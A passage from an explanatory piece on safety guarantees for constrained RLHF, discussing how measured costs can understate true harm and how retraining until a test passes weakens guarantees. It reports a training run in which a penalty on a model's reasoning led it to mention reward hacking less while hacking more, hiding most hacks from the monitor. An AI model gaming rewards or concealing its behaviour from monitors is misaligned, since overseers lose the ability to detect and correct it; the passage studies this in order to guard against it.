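The theory counts a refusal ("no solution found") as safe, but the developer may still go on to release a model that breaks the limit. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to the base model, but that model may break the limit too, and by more. A developer may also retrain and test again until something passes, which weakens the guarantee because each retry is another chance to pass by luck.

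### When the measured cost is not the real one

All of these tests, and the Seldonian guarantee, apply to the cost as the team measures it. For HC-RLHF, that cost is the output of a learned cost model on prompts from the same distribution as in training. If the cost model misses 30% of the harmful answers, a measured rate of 0.8% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.14%, and a policy that violates a 1% limit passes. To detect this, people would have to read answers that the cost model had accepted, and only three or four in every thousand would be harmful.

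Training can widen the gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

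If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. If a team had limited hacking-related terms to half their initial frequency, the run would have met that limit comfortably. The multiplier would have settled and fresh data would have confirmed that the limit was met, even as the behavior it was meant to prevent became more common.

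This was a small run and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

The features of the solutions exposed the problem because the penalty on the reasoning did not act on them directly. A team can prepare for this problem by keeping at least one measure of each constraint out of training, preferably one based on what the model did rather than what it wrote about its actions. That measure can also fail, and it covers only behavior that someone thought to measure. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their framework, which does not prevent undesirable behavior that the user never considered.
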